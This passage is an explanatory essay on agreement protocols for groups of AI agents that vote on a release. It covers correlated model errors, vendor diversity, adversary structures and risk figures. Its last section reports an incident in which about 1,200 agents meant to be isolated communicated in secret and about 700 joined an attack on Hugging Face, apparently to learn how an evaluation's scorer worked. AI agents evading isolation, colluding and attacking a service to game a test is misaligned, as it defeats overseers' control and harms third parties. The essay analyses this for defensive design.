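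Even a large supply of different models has a floor if their errors are correlated. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive one for true-or-false questions. In their model, whether an agent errs depends on a hidden score that combines the question's difficulty, which all agents share, with noise specific to that agent. If each agent has accuracy α, and the shared part makes up a fraction ρ of the score's variance, the error rate of an unlimited number of agents approaches

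Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for the best possible way of combining the answers. For agents that are each 80 percent accurate, the error never falls below about 12 percent if ρ = 0.5, or 3 percent if ρ = 0.2.

Lowering the correlation would therefore help, but choosing models from different families may not lower it by much. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between the error correlations of models in the same family and those of unrelated models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) did find a difference, but it had little practical effect.

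They asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one set of measurements, which used classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 10 percent of false claims, the formula shows that this change lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving each model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 lowers that share to 2.0 percent, so in this case halving the error rate helps more than pairing different families.

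The measured effect was no larger. When two models came from the same family, both accepted 9.8 percent of false claims, compared with 8.9 percent when they came from different families. With another type of classifier, the order reversed, with 8.4 percent for same-family pairs and 8.9 percent for different-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a company would learn much more by testing the models it intends to combine than by checking whether they share a family.

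Choosing models by measured differences seems to help. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for a high diversity score with other groups of similar capability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. Most of the reported gains were modest, such as a drop from 4.6 to 3.2 wrong answers per 100 questions on one benchmark. On the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, wrong answers fell by 4.3 per 100, but right answers also fell by 1.2 because the group more often failed to reach a majority. That would still be a good tradeoff for a release vote that treats "no majority" as a rejection.

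### Listing the agents that may fall together

The bound f does not distinguish between agents. Agents from one vendor may share a model, an update system and a set of administrators, so an attacker might compromise them together. A company that buys agents from several vendors can describe this with an adversary structure, which is a list of all the sets of agents that an attacker might control at the same time. If a set is on the list, so is every smaller set within it. The usual bound is the special case in which the list contains every set of at most f agents.

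According to *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures*, Hirt and Maurer extended the classical limits to such lists. Agreement without signatures is possible if and only if no three sets on the list together include every agent. When any f of the n agents may be compromised, three sets can include every agent exactly when n ≤ 3f, so the condition reduces to the usual one-third limit.

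Suppose an attacker might control all the agents from any one vendor. If there are only three vendors, the three sets of agents that could be compromised together include every agent, so no protocol without signatures can guarantee both agreement and validity. The block argument for the one-third limit proves this if we treat each vendor's agents as one block. Buying a hundred agents from each vendor doesn't help, because the attacker still needs to control only one block.

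Four vendors are enough when messages arrive on time, no matter how many agents each vendor supplies. Each vendor can supply one representative. The four representatives vote using the oral-messages algorithm with f = 1, then send the result to all the other agents. At most one representative is compromised, so every honest agent receives the same result from at least three of them and adopts it.

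In *Multivalued Consensus*, Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026) give an argument that works for any list in which no three sets together include every agent. Each agent sends its vote to everyone and accepts a value only if the agents that did not send it that value form a set on the list. Suppose two honest agents each accept a value. The agents that did not send the first its value form one listed set, those that did not send the second its value form another, and the compromised agents form a third. These three sets can't include every agent, so some honest agent lies outside all of them. That agent sent each of the two the value it accepted, and it sent the same vote to both, so the two values are the same. An agent may also accept nothing, so a complete protocol needs further steps.

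For the company's seven agents, the way the vendors divide the group determines which protocol it needs.

| Agents per vendor | Can an ordinary protocol with f = 2 survive the loss of any one vendor? | Can any protocol without signatures do so? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | No, the largest vendor has three agents | No, three vendors cover everyone |
| 2, 2, 2, 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 1, 1, 1 | No, the largest vendor has four agents | Yes, with one representative per vendor |

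In the last row, the company can lose more than half of its agents and still reach agreement. But two compromised agents from different vendors could control two of the four representatives, whereas an ordinary f = 2 protocol would withstand those two agents. The list improves protection against one pattern of attack and weakens it against another, so it's useful only if it matches the real risks.

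If any two vendors might fail together, the company needs seven vendors, since three pairs can cover six. Signatures reduce these numbers when messages arrive on time. Mizrahi and Wattenhofer explain that where the usual model requires fewer than half of the participants to be faulty, this one requires that no two listed sets cover everyone. Three vendors would therefore be enough for a signed vote that must withstand the failure of one. Signed broadcast from a single sender works for any list, just as it works for any f in the usual model.

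The same description works for groups that agree on numbers by averaging. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) gives an example with four nodes, in which node 1 alone, node 2 alone, or nodes 3 and 4 together may fail. Exact agreement without signatures is impossible here because these three sets cover all four nodes.

Protocols for general lists can also require more communication. Mizrahi and Wattenhofer constructed lists for which error-free agreement on a long message increases communication by a factor proportional to the cube root of the number of participants. In synchronous networks, allowing a negligible chance of error avoids this increase, because participants can compare short hashes instead of the whole message. For seven agents voting on a release, the extra communication is unlikely to matter.

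### How much a mix of vendors lowers the risk

A protocol that survives the loss of one vendor can still fail if another agent is compromised at the same time. Suppose the seven agents come from four vendors, divided 2, 2, 2 and 1. Each vendor has an independent 2 percent chance of an event that compromises all its agents. As before, each agent also has a separate 5 percent chance of being compromised. The chance that more than f = 2 agents are compromised falls only from 2.4 to 1.9 percent.

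The gain is small because losing a vendor with two agents leaves the system unable to tolerate another compromised agent. There is then a 23 percent chance that at least one of the other five was compromised separately. The company also has four vendors that can fail instead of one. If the separate risk per agent is 1 percent instead of 5, using several vendors lowers the total risk from 2.0 to 0.5 percent. Adding vendors therefore works best when the company also protects each agent well.

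The calculation assumes that different vendors fail independently, but different vendor names don't guarantee this. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. They knew of no public statement linking the two models. If one of four vendors resells another's model, an attack on that model may compromise both vendors' agents, so the four vendors count as only three separate groups.

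Separate models may also depend on the same host, software library or document store. If an attacker could compromise every agent through one of these, the list has to include the set of all agents, and no protocol can then guarantee anything. The company would have to remove the shared dependency or protect it separately.

### Hundreds of agents acting together

Agents can also act together without an outside attacker. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that they mainly seemed to want to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal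 the answers. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports METR's estimate that 90 percent of the agents active on their shared message board when the attack began took part in it. About 95 percent of the participants ran the same internal OpenAI model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and most never joined the board, so these figures don't show that 90 percent of all copies would behave this way. They also don't separate the effect of sharing a model from the effects of having similar tasks and reading one another's messages.

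The incident weakens one common reason for choosing a small f, which is that an attacker would have to take over agents one by one. Agents that depart from their instructions to pursue a shared aim count as Byzantine, even if nobody has broken into them. If a release vote affected such an aim, more than two of the seven agents might work against the company from the start. The incident doesn't contradict any theorem about agreement, because the agents were not running a Byzantine agreement protocol and nobody had set a bound f.

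It also bears on the private vote proposed earlier as a defence against persuasion. That defence works only if agents can't read one another's messages before they vote, and OpenAI had also intended its agents to be isolated. A company that relies on a private vote has to check every service its agents share, including those not designed for messaging.
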